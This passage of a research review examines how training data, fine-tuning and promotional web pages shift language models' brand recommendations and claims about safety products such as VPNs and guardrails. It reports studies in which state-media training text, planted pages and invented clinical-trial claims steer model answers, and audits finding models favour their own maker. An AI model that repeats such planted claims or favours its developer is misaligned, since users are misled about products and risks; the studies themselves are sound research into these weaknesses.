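After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time. Other state media and general Chinese text also raised the rate, but Waight and colleagues report that scripted news had the strongest effect and general Chinese text the weakest. This ordering separates the effect of the text's slant from that of its language and, in part, from that of its subject. The original model and the version trained on general web pages both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

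This experiment is closer to real conditions than the brand tests because the text was genuine, the model was larger, the judge read written answers, and the effect remained after a round of fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning was light and in another language, and the state's text came near the end of training, when new material tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the result as a plausible mechanism. The 80% figure measures only the direction of the change, so a slightly warmer answer counted as much as one that reversed the original.

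The studies of commercial models cannot show cause, because nobody outside the companies can change the training data, but they do rule out some simple explanations. For questions unrelated to China, raters preferred the Chinese answers 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce. The gap between languages was also wider in the larger models. When a language model judged the answers, it rated the Chinese one more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If state text in the training data is the cause, its influence was not weaker in the larger models. Chinese text that the state did not shape may also be more favourable to China than English text is, which would explain part of the gap.

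Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the added-training study with the newer Llama 3.1. For the paper's companion website, they also used the newest models available at publication to replicate the studies of memorised phrases, Chinese and English answers, and the 37 countries. The pattern is therefore not confined to one generation of chatbots.

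### How far vendors resemble a state

Waight and colleagues write that their argument applies to any large institution that makes text easy to obtain, including companies. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that few others use and that is rare in the training data.

Vendors of safety products meet the first two conditions, at least within their own niche. They publish steadily and repeat the same figures and slogans, which other sites copy. Their press releases spread in a similar way to Chinese state text, where only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The condition about language seems not to apply, since most vendors write in English, but a product name can have a similar effect. If nearly every page that names a guardrail repeats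 the vendor's account, a model's answer to a question about that guardrail will be based on little else. The vendor's share of the text about its product could then exceed the Chinese state's share of the documents about China's leaders.

A state with strong control of the media can remove criticism, so a model's training text in that country's language may rarely include the opposing view. The analogy fails because a vendor cannot do this. Its competitors publish comparison pages that rank its product second, customers complain on forums, and regulators post their findings. The experiment with mixed true and false text suggests that such disagreement would weaken the effect of any one company's claims.

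But competitors contradict one another mainly about which product is best, and they all benefit from the claim that the whole category works. A VPN company will dispute that a rival's service is faster, but neither company gains by pointing out that VPNs do little against identity theft. If training on vendor content does create a slant, it should be stronger for a type of product than for a brand. Many of the overstatements that Prakash and colleagues recorded were about VPNs in general, which fits this expectation, although their graders were also less likely to catch errors about named products.

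Disagreement between sellers doesn't supply a correct figure either. If one vendor advertises that its guardrail stops 99% of attacks and a rival claims on its blog that the guardrail misses half, a model's training data may contain both self-interested claims but no measurement. Many people saw the events that China's government and its critics argue about, whereas Grigg argued that nobody knows the true figure for some safety products.

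### From brand preferences to efficacy claims

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether vendor content in training data makes a model overstate how well a safety product works. The experiments closest to ordinary pretraining used small models, up to 1.3 billion parameters for Graf and colleagues and 7 billion for Zhang and colleagues, and trained them far less than a commercial developer would. Among the fine-tuned models in the table, those above 700 million parameters kept the least of the preference, so the slant might vanish at commercial scale, but the results for state media suggest it might persist. Preference optimisation, which Graf and colleagues left out, can also change which brands a model favours.

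Most of the pretraining evidence also concerns choices between two brands. A preference for Boeing over Airbus doesn't measure any error in what the model says about either company's safety record. Some of the training passages made claims about performance, for example that one company's vaccine protects better against new variants, but the experiments scored only which name the model preferred. The closest result to an efficacy claim is the false figure for Relyvrio, which came from thousands of documents concentrated at the end of training.

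Likelihoods are a further step away from what users see. Suppose a model gives one prewritten answer a probability of 0.0012 and the same answer with the brand names swapped a probability of 0.0010. The test counts this as a preference for the first brand. If a user asked the question in a chat, the model would most likely write neither sentence and might say that both brands have their strengths. A real shift in likelihoods may therefore never affect the answers users see. It can also understate the problem, because a written answer can leave out a product's faults or invent a number to support a preference, and comparing two fixed sentences detects neither.

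An experiment on efficacy could combine parts of these designs. Researchers could invent a guardrail, so that no model has prior knowledge of it, and write white papers, press releases and buyer's guides claiming that it stops 99% of attacks. A smaller set of test reports would put the figure at 80%. The researchers would mix both sets into ordinary pretraining text, vary the ratio between the two sets, and then apply supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to the models. They would ask in many wordings what share of attacks the guardrail stops, and subtract 80 from the answers. In a control version, the same documents would attribute the 99% figure to a university laboratory. If the models gave the same answer in both versions, that would suggest a seller's claim influences them as much as an independent test does.

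## Audits of the brands that models prefer

Auditors count the brands that finished models recommend, usually without access to the models' training data. In a training experiment, by contrast, researchers know what text they added and look for its effect. Most audits have covered consumer goods and cloud services, and hardly any have covered safety products.

### From free answers to a preference score

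A chatbot may mention half a dozen brands over several paragraphs, so an audit needs a rule for deciding which ones to count. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure called ChoiceEval in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*. They defined nine kinds of customer, such as budget-conscious and health-conscious ones, and had GPT-4o write 23 questions for each kind on each of ten topics, from laptops to universities. In March 2025 they put these 2,070 questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each in a new chat. GPT-4o then read every answer five times, listing the top five recommendations each time. For each answer, the researchers recorded the five names that appeared most often across those lists.

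For each topic, the score is the share of a model's answers that include the model's most frequent recommendation in their top five. The average across topics was 76% for GPT-4o, 71% for Gemini and 70% for DeepSeek.

A high share of answers naming one brand is stronger evidence of a preference when there are more plausible answers. If a category has only eight serious brands, a model that chose five at random for each answer would include any given brand in 62.5% of its answers. Gemini included Samsung in 91% of its answers about smartphones and Stanford in 85% of its answers about universities. The Stanford result is much stronger evidence of a preference, because there are thousands of universities.

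ChoiceEval also compares regions by taking the natural logarithm of (*a* + 0.5) / (*b* + 0.5), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of recommendations of brands from two regions. Equal numbers give zero. For GPT-4o's hotel recommendations, the average for the United States against Europe was 1.17, or about 3.2 American chains for each European one. For laptops it was 4.96, or about 140 to one, mostly because few large laptop makers are European, so an equal split is not always the neutral result.

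No true ranking of hotels or running shoes exists, so Rienecker and colleagues compared the models' suggestions on some topics with market data. The ten largest running-shoe brands by sales included four American, three European and three Asian companies, while the models' top suggestions were mostly American. Sales measure a company's size rather than the quality of its shoes, so the comparison cannot show that the preference is mistaken. They suggest that training data and user feedback caused the preferences, but they did not test either explanation.

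### The brand a model names and the brand it picks

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, avoided the need for a true ranking by comparing each model with itself. In autumn 2026 he asked 102 models about 42 categories of brand, from soda to cloud providers, in four ways. In three, the models had to name, choose, or recommend a brand, replying with only its name. In the fourth, they gave a free-form recommendation and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

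All four questions allow any brand, so a model that always produced the most familiar one would give the same answer each time. For each of the 42 categories, Parikh compared the models' most common answer when asked to name a brand with their most common answer to each of the other three questions. The answers differed in 6 categories when models had to choose a brand, in 16 when they had to recommend one, and in 26 when they picked one after recommending. Where the answer changed, the models largely moved to the same new brand.

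| Category | Most often named | Most often recommended | Most often picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging app | WhatsApp | Signal | Signal |
| Browser | Chrome | Firefox | Firefox |
| Search engine | Google | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| Running shoe | Nike | Brooks | Brooks |
| Airline | Delta | Singapore Airlines | Singapore Airlines |
| Electric car | Tesla | Tesla | Hyundai |

The brand that a model named appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists but was its final pick only 31% of the time. When the brand was on the list, the model picked it 37% of the time, not much more often than a random draw from the list would (30%).

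The first three rows count against the simple theory that the brand with the most marketing wins. Google, which owns Chrome and its own search engine, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can far outspend the makers of the alternatives. Signal and Firefox are free and come from non-profit organisations, so reviewers are unlikely to earn a commission on them. DuckDuckGo is a company that advertises, but it is tiny next to Google.

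A weaker version of the theory could still be true, because the makers of all three products promote them on privacy, and independent guides that recommend the products may repeat the makers' descriptions. The other picks are not consistently from small advertisers either, since they include Hyundai's electric cars and Apple's laptops.

Product quality is another possible explanation. Signal is a sensible recommendation for someone who cares most about privacy, but someone who wants to reach relatives may be better off with WhatsApp. Parikh's questions included no such needs, so they had no right answer.

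### Where in training the pick changes

Parikh also looked for the stage of training that produces these picks. He used OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B, three open models whose developer had released a copy after each stage. A model that has only been pretrained cannot answer questions reliably, but it can finish a sentence. When the sentence began "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", the pretrained copy of Tulu continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. When it began "A well-known web browser is", that copy continued with Chrome in 10. The model had therefore already learned to associate Firefox with advice during pretraining on web text.

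To compare the stages, Parikh gave each copy a list of three brands, including the brand the 102 models named most often and the brand they picked most often. He then calculated the probability that each brand would come right after "I'd pick". The table gives the picked brand's share against the named brand, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during preference optimisation (90% interval) |
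|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

The data for preference optimisation contained almost no brand recommendations. Parikh looked for requests for advice in the 26 categories among 260,000 pairs of answers used for the OLMo 3 models. The preferred answer named the eventual pick first in three cases, and the rejected answer did so in one. The fine-tuning data had somewhat more examples and mostly recommended the market leader (43 cases against 8), but fine-tuning barely changed which brand the models picked on this test.

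The change also affected choices that didn't involve brands. Asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimisation, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Company marketing is unlikely to explain that shift. Parikh suspects it came from the models that judged which answers were better. A judge that rewards answers for sounding considered might teach a model to avoid the obvious choice on any subject, from sauces to browsers.

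The evidence for this is partial. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu, and preference optimisation moved Tulu's picks 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. But Parikh had to compare Tulu with a later version of GPT-4o than the one that did the rating. A similar test on the OLMo models, with Qwen 3 32B as the teacher, found no clear movement. Parikh's search could also have missed indirect associations in the data, such as answers that praise privacy without naming a browser.

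For OLMo 3 7B, the timing depends on the measure. When Parikh had the model write out its picks from lists it had produced, the picked brand's share rose only from 34% to 36% during preference optimisation. It reached 42% after the final stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. All three models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe.

These results make it harder to infer a finished model's answers from the text added in pretraining. In Parikh's models, preference optimisation alone changed brand choices roughly as much as one-sided passages in pretraining did in Graf and colleagues' test, although the two tests differ too much for a close comparison. Vendor content in pretraining could help make a brand a candidate but have little effect on which candidate the finished model chooses.

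### The same page under a real and an invented name

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) audited GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar by asking them 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty in Italy, with web search on and off. They repeated each question with descriptions of different buyers and collected 19,200 answers, which mentioned 1,176 brands often enough to analyse. They measured each brand's popularity by the number of Google searches for its name.

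With web search on, the chatbots mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. A tenfold increase in Google searches for a brand was associated with 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers with web search off and 0.89 more with it on, so web search did not reduce the advantage of popular brands. One possible reason is that GPT-5.5 often included popular brands in its searches. On travel questions, 45% of its mentions of the most popular brands were of brands it had named in its first search, before it had seen any web page, compared with 7% for the least popular.

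People search for a brand because they have seen its advertisements, because it is good or because they already own it. The correlation cannot separate these causes, so Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment. For each of 24 questions, they gave a model five product pages and asked it to rank them. They changed only the names on one page, and separately rewrote its text without changing any facts. Four models, with DeepSeek V3.2 added, produced 38,400 rankings in the main experiment.

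| Comparison | Gain for the first version, in positions out of five |
|---|---|
| Real brand and product name, against invented ones | 0.44 |
| Real product name, against an invented one under the same real brand | 0.14 |
| A less popular real brand, against an invented brand | 0.19 |
| A more popular real brand, against a less popular one (neither sells the product) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Rewritten text, against the original | 0.02 (not significant) |

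The page's average rank was 3.21 with real brand names and 3.65 with invented ones. Being a real brand mattered, but among real brands that did not sell the product, the more popular ones had no clear advantage. The advantage of well-known brands in ordinary answers may therefore come mainly from being considered at all.

The page described the same product each time, so differences in the stated features cannot explain the gap. A model could treat a familiar name as a sign of quality, as many buyers do. This is somewhat reasonable for a safety product, because an unknown company that handles all of a user's internet traffic is a real risk. But a new guardrail with excellent test results would face the same disadvantage as a bad one.

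The rewrites made the text more fluent, more authoritative or better organised. None moved the page by more than a few hundredths of a position on average. Because the rewrites could not add facts, this result doesn't cover a vendor that adds a claim such as "blocks 99% of attacks" to its page. Monaco and colleagues also kept web search off, so the rewrites could not affect whether a search engine would find the page.

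The advantage for popular brands is compatible with Parikh's finding that models abandon the market leader, because the two audits count different things. Monaco and colleagues counted every brand mentioned in an answer, and Parikh's market leaders also appeared in most lists of recommendations. They lost only when the model had to pick one brand, and the winners, such as Firefox and Brooks, were also well known. Fame may get a brand onto the list, and preferences learned late in training then affect which one the model picks.

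Web search may also matter less for short questions than these chatbots' results suggest. When Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 his recommendation questions with web search available, it searched in none of the 42 categories. GPT-5.5, by contrast, searched in 98% of Monaco and colleagues' calls with search on. A preference from training can therefore reach the user directly when a model doesn't search, and through its choice of search terms when it does.

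### Models that recommend their own maker

In Parikh's AI assistant category, Anthropic's models recommended Claude, Anthropic's own product, in 92% of their answers, while models from other laboratories recommended it in 15%. Claude's quality and public reputation were the same for both groups, so neither explains the 77-point gap. Ordinary web marketing is also a poor explanation, because other developers' models can learn from the same public pages. A more likely cause is that Anthropic trains its models to identify themselves as Claude. Models did not always favor their own developer's products, since Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other laboratories' models did.

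*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested the effect of a model's identity directly. Some models don't reliably identify themselves when queried through the programming interface, so the researchers could use one sentence of instructions to tell GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT or, falsely, that it was Gemini. In one experiment, they posed as a software executive considering a proposal for a new security product, built around either GPT or Gemini, and asked the model to rate it on a seven-point scale.

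When the instructions identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it rated the GPT version 5.74 on average and the Gemini version 5.62. When they identified it as Gemini, the ratings were 5.60 and 5.88. The model's training data was the same in both conditions, so marketing, product quality and fame cannot explain the reversal. The differences were small, though, and less consistent in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which showed no clear preference for its own maker's version when the instructions identified it correctly.

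In the same study, GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website favoured its own name in 90–98% of pairings with positive and negative words. Through the programming interface, when given no sentence about its identity, it did so in close to the 50% expected by chance. Most audits use the programming interface, so they could miss a preference that ordinary users encounter.

### Cloud services in generated code

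When a model writes software, it often has to choose a company's service, for example to store files or convert speech to text. The user may not recognize this choice as a recommendation. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, all now old, programming tasks in 30 areas and identified the services in the code. Google's and Amazon's services appeared most often. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs, although DeepSeek has no tie to Google. When users supplied code that already used a service, the models replaced that service in 2% of cases.

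Market share only partly explains these preferences. For cloud hosting, Amazon held 32% of the market and appeared in just over 30% of the generated code, but Microsoft's Azure held 23% and appeared in only 2%. Microsoft is famous and has a large marketing budget, so neither fame nor advertising explains Azure's low share of the code. The amount of sample code on the public web might explain it. Some of that code is also vendor content, since cloud companies publish their own tutorials. Zhang and colleagues could not inspect the training data to check.

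In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour services from companies linked to their developers. They measured how often each model chose its affiliated company, then subtracted the average rate at which three unaffiliated models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, chose that same company. This removes any preference that models might share because a service is popular or well documented. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its programs, and the three unaffiliated models averaged 28.2%, so its score was +18.8 percentage points.

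Six of the ten affiliated models had significantly positive scores, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −4.5 and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite scored −13.8. A company policy of self-promotion would be unlikely to produce opposite results in two of the company's models. The unaffiliated models also varied widely, from 19% to 34% for Google's services, so a score of two or three points is weak evidence that affiliation matters.

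The scores were higher when the models worked as agents and wrote ten files for one project. All seven models tested this way favoured their affiliated company, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached +39.2 points. When it chose Google for the first file, it also chose Google 90% of the time in later files that did not depend on the first. The order of options also had a large effect. In a follow-up with four of the agents, 67% of files used the affiliated company's service when the prompt listed it first, and 30% did when it came last. Catal and colleagues measured only the code and drew no conclusion about intent or cause.

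Audits that count only brands can miss cases where a model writes its own code instead of choosing a company's product. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent open-ended tasks and recorded 2,430 tool choices. Their company, Amplifying, sells services to software vendors, so it has an interest in showing that these choices matter. Writing its own code was the agent's most common choice overall and occurred in 12 of the 20 categories. This is hard to attribute to vendor marketing, since no vendor gains from it.

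### Audits that cover safety products

No published audit appears to have counted which VPNs, antivirus programs, AI-text detectors or guardrails language models choose and compared the counts with independent tests. Prakash and colleagues graded advice about VPNs and password managers, but their scores do not measure which brand a model would choose. Lehr and colleagues used a fictional security product in their experiment. Among the products in Parikh's categories, Signal, Firefox and DuckDuckGo are the closest to security products, though people use them mainly to send messages and browse the web, and privacy is one reason to choose them over a rival.

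Three of the 20 scenarios that Catal and colleagues used concern safety. One asks for code that screens text for unsafe content, and the options include Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and guardrails from Amazon and IBM. The other two concern storing passwords and encryption keys. The published scores are averages over all 20 scenarios, so a preference for an affiliated guardrail could be larger or smaller than the overall figure. The researchers have released their materials, so anyone could rerun these three scenarios separately.

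An audit of safety products could go further than one of running shoes, because the performance of some safety products can be measured. If a model picks product A in 20% of its answers, B in 70% and C in 10%, the harm to users depends on how much the products differ in performance.

| Invented example | Share of picks | If they are antivirus programs: malware caught | If they are guardrails: attacks stopped |
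|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 99% | 95% |
| B | 70% | 98% | 70% |
| C | 10% | 97% | 60% |
| Average, weighted by picks | | 98.1% | 74.0% |

The preference for B is equally strong in both cases, but compared with always choosing A, it reduces protection by 0.9 percentage points for antivirus users and by 21 points for guardrail users. A real audit would also have to compare false alarms and prices, since B might be better on either.

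The researchers could test whether the model favours B for its fame by putting the test results in the prompt and swapping the product names between them. If the model still chose B when B's name was attached to the worst results, quality could not be the reason. If it switched to whichever name had the best results, it might have chosen B originally only because it had never learned the test results.

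## Experiments with promotional pages in search results

After a chatbot searches the web, a ranking program usually narrows down the pages by scoring them for relevance and credibility, and the language model writes its answer from the passages that remain, according to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The model does not separately calculate how trustworthy each passage is. It predicts each word of the answer from the question and the passages together, so anything in a passage, including a sales claim, can influence the answer.

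A model's preference for a well-known brand doesn't help that brand if the search step leaves it out. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) built a small search system for skincare with ten product descriptions, one from a well-known brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. The system measured how closely each description matched the shopper's request and passed the closest matches to language models. When it passed on all ten, the models recommended the known brand every time. When it passed on only five, the known brand was never among them, so the models never recommended it. Commercial chatbots may partly offset this effect by putting famous names in their searches, as Monaco and colleagues found with GPT-5.5.

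### Early experiments

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "generative engine optimisation" in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*. They rewrote web pages and measured how prominently each page featured in the generated answer. The best rewrites, which added material such as statistics and quotations, raised this visibility by up to 40%. An answer can quote a page at length and still disagree with it, so visibility doesn't measure persuasion. As Liu and colleagues point out, such experiments also start with pages the system is already considering, so they don't show whether an ordinary publisher could get a page that far.

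Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied persuasion more directly in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They showed models real web pages that gave opposite answers to a contested question and recorded which answer the model adopted. A page's relevance to the question mattered most. Features that people tend to look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, made little difference.

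In later experiments, however, some signs of rigour had a large effect. The results may differ because the researchers changed different things. Monaco and colleagues made product pages sound more authoritative without adding facts, and the pages hardly moved in the models' rankings. Chu and Hou allowed new claims in the text, and the models often changed their recommendation.

### A claim that breaks a tie

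Chu and Hou tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on skincare recommendations. They chose skincare because buyers cannot judge its quality before buying, which is also true of most security products. In the first test, ten products had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, and only one had a real brand name. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. With only two products to choose from, they picked it about 95% of the time.

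This preference was easy to overcome on average. Averaged over the three models, an invented brand won half of the two-product comparisons once its rating was 0.075 stars higher, its price was 7.3% lower, or it had 1.6 times as many reviews. But the models differed widely. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Even at the largest rating advantages, it won no more than about 43% of the time with Claude, so the 0.075-star threshold does not apply to that model.

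Chu and Hou then made the two products identical again and added marketing language to the invented brand's description. Without that language, the invented brand won about 4% of the time.

| Language added to the invented brand's description | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague mention of expert input | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| Expert involvement and a successful clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% |
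| A string of grander endorsements and awards | 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Popularity and satisfied users | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% |

All of this evidence was invented. With the claim of a clinical trial, the invented brand got 73.3% of the wins on average, which Chu and Hou converted into an equivalent gain in rating. Their figures imply that rating advantages of 0.1 and 0.2 stars produced 64.3% and 76.7% of wins. A straight line between those points puts 73.3% at 0.1 + 0.1 × (73.3 − 64.3) / (76.7 − 64.3), or about 0.17 stars. Claude has no equivalent because the brand won more often with the trial claim than with any rating advantage.

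The models may have been reasoning soundly, since a successful trial would be a good reason to prefer one of two otherwise identical creams, and they had no way to check whether it took place. The vague claim, which resembles much ordinary advertising, had little effect. A specific claim that looked like a research result was effective, and a white paper's "blocks 99% of attacks" is a similar claim. Chu and Hou did not test such language on products with measurable specifications, though they found the same preference for known brands among batteries and charging cables.

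### When every brand makes the claim

If citing an invented trial is so effective, every seller has a reason to do it. Chu and Hou again used lists of ten products, with one known brand and nine invented ones. They gave the same kind of clinical claim to one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands and kept the known brand's description neutral.

| Invented brands making the claim | Known brand's share of recommendations | Average share for each brand making the claim |
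|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The last column shows the known brand's loss divided by the number of brands making the claim. When only one brand made the claim, that brand received four-fifths of the recommendations. When all nine made it, the claim no longer distinguished any of them, and the models mostly returned to the known brand. The return was almost complete for Claude (99.4%) and less so for Gemini (84.9%).

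Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had held back. The comparison doesn't quite fit their numbers. An unknown brand's recommendation rate was zero when no brand made the claim and 0.7% when all did, so the unknown brands were no worse off as a group. Chu and Hou also report that brands without the claim got no recommendations in 1,414 trials in which a competitor made it, but those brands would have got none anyway. In these results, the first brand to make the claim gains a large advantage, which shrinks as others do the same.

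The experiment recorded only which brand the model chose, and the gain disappears only from that choice. If ten guardrail companies all advertise that they stop 99% of attacks, none gains an advantage when a model picks one of the ten, but a model that repeats the claim can still overstate how well guardrails work in general.

### Popularity and marketing cues

In Chu and Hou's tests of marketing language, neither product was better, but each shopping task in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a correct answer. The model chose from a small set of products, typically five. Exactly one met all of the user's requirements, and the others each lacked one required feature. Tang and colleagues added a promotional cue to one of the worse products and measured how often the model still chose the best one. The table gives accuracy before and after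 adding the cue, in per cent, and the change in percentage points.

| Cue added to a worse product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sales | 86.5 → 62.5 (−24.0) | 84.0 → 55.5 (−28.5) | 86.0 → 66.5 (−19.5) | 89.5 → 71.0 (−18.5) |
| A prestigious brand | 86.5 → 76.5 (−10.0) | 93.5 → 84.5 (−9.0) | 86.0 → 77.5 (−8.5) | 89.5 → 84.0 (−5.5) |
| Discounts and low stock | 86.5 → 84.0 (−2.5) | 72.0 → 72.5 (+0.5) | 86.0 → 68.0 (−18.0) | 89.5 → 90.0 (+0.5) |

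(The paper prints Gemini 3 Pro's loss from the sales cue as 24.5 points, which does not match its own accuracies.)

Claims of popularity lowered accuracy the most in every model. Sales pressure affected only GPT-4o. This agrees with Chu and Hou's finding that GPT-4o-mini was the only model they tested that responded much to limited stock. Small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any cue varied between 72% and 94% across the shopping tests.

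Signs of prestige had a larger effect when the task was to choose the best research paper. Adding a famous laboratory's name to a weaker paper lowered the score of Gemini 3 Pro by 38 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 32.5, DeepSeek-R1 by 17 and GPT-4o by 10. This result is more worrying for efficacy claims, because a company can fund, co-write or help design a study that carries a respected institution's name, as Evolv allegedly did.

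These losses depend on the options being close. Tang and colleagues repeated the job-recruitment version with GPT-4o and made the weaker candidates miss two of three requirements instead of one. A fake recommendation from an authority had cut accuracy by 11.5 points when they missed one, but it had no effect when they missed two, and accuracy stayed at about 99%. Consistent with this, differences in rating, price and reviews explained 82% of the variation in the models' rankings across Chu and Hou's trials, while brand names explained about 1%.

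This is less reassuring for safety products, because in these experiments the better option also looked better on the page. Vendors may advertise a 99% success rate both for a guardrail that stops 95% of attacks and for one that stops 60%. The two would then look equal to the model despite the large difference in performance.

### Whether models discount a seller's interest

A careful reader gives less weight to a claim when the person making it stands to profit. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* In simple scenarios that spelled out each source's incentives, models discounted self-interested advice much as people do. They did so less consistently with real sponsored advertisements, partly because other details in the text distracted them, but drawing their attention to the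 advertiser's motives helped.

A related test comes from medical research, where "spin" is wording that makes an inconclusive trial sound like a success, for example by stressing a minor outcome that improved. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 22 models interpret trial abstracts with and without spin. The models were more susceptible to spin than human experts and repeated some of it in their plain-language summaries, though they could generally recognise it when asked. Vendors' white papers use the same techniques, but spin doesn't always reflect a financial interest, since researchers with nothing to sell also want positive results.

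Pradhan and Goley (2026) again found a gap between recognising a problem and acting on it in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source supported its estimate with a description of its method and, in some versions, an impossible statistic. In one case, it reported a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for sampling error) only 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 customers. With a retention rate of 75%, the interval should be about 2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or 3.5 percentage points wide.

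When Pradhan and Goley asked the models to review this claim's statistics on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, however, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method raised a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. When asked which source was most credible, the models chose the one with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% when the same source gave a bare estimate. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the interval looked suspicious, but they usually relied on the source anyway.

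Technical jargon from the wrong field added almost no influence, so the models responded to whether a method suited the question, but a competent white paper would pass that check. Telling the models exactly which statistical errors to look for did not solve the problem, because those that became more sceptical of the impossible figures also became more sceptical of valid ones.

Pradhan and Goley also varied whether sources disclosed a conflict of interest, but their main results concern the statistics. None of these findings apply directly to web search, because the experiments supplied the information that would give a model reason to discount a claim. A trade site may reprint a press release without naming its author, and a model would then have to work out the seller's interest before it could discount the claim.

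### Field tests with new and familiar names

Laboratory tests hand the model its pages. To find out whether promotion works on the real web, researchers have to publish something and wait.

*Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes a test by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, including the tool that collected the data. Ahrefs published 34 pages, such as "best of" lists and reviews, on five websites. Some pages promoted its new conference, Ahrefs Evolve, and others promoted its established software. From February to May 2026, Ahrefs tracked 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot.

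Makosiewicz looked at combinations of question and chatbot that had not produced a mention of the conference before the pages appeared. Afterward, 72 of them did, and 82% of these new mentions came in answers that cited one of Ahrefs' pages. For the software, the figure was 6%, because the chatbots had plenty of other pages that already named the company. For the same query, Copilot named the conference in 65% of its answers by May, while ChatGPT never named it.

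The "backfire" in the title happened alongside the gains, not as a later penalty. Of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference, 43% did not mention the conference and recommended competing events from the same page. When a chatbot retrieved such a page without citing it, 74% of the answers left the conference out. For the software pages, the corresponding figures were 11% and 15%. A self-promotional list has to name competitors to look like a list, and a model can take names from it without accepting its ranking.

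The experiment had no comparison group, such as a similar conference that nobody promoted, so some of the rise may have had other causes. The pages probably caused most of it, because the new answers cited them. The effect was also unstable. Between its first and last citations of a page, a chatbot cited that page on only about one in three days.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on public websites about three topics and put questions to ten AI search services for a week. Two of the topics were invented, which makes it easier to trace a claim back to its source. One was a nonexistent technical concept with a claimed performance gain of 94.7%, and the other was a fictional keyboard. The third topic was the familiar debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each article contained markers, meaning names and figures that appeared nowhere else.

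| Topic | Services that cited the articles, out of 10 | Answers citing them* | Answers containing a marker* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Programmers debate | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

*Counting only services that cited the articles, from the day each first did so.

Over the whole week and all ten services, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles, and nearly three-quarters of those answers were about the invented concept. Liu and colleagues then tried ten more invented topics, including a toy, a theme park and a bookstore. They published only three posts on each, but the services still cited posts about nine of the ten at least once. The exception was a storage box whose name the services apparently misread.

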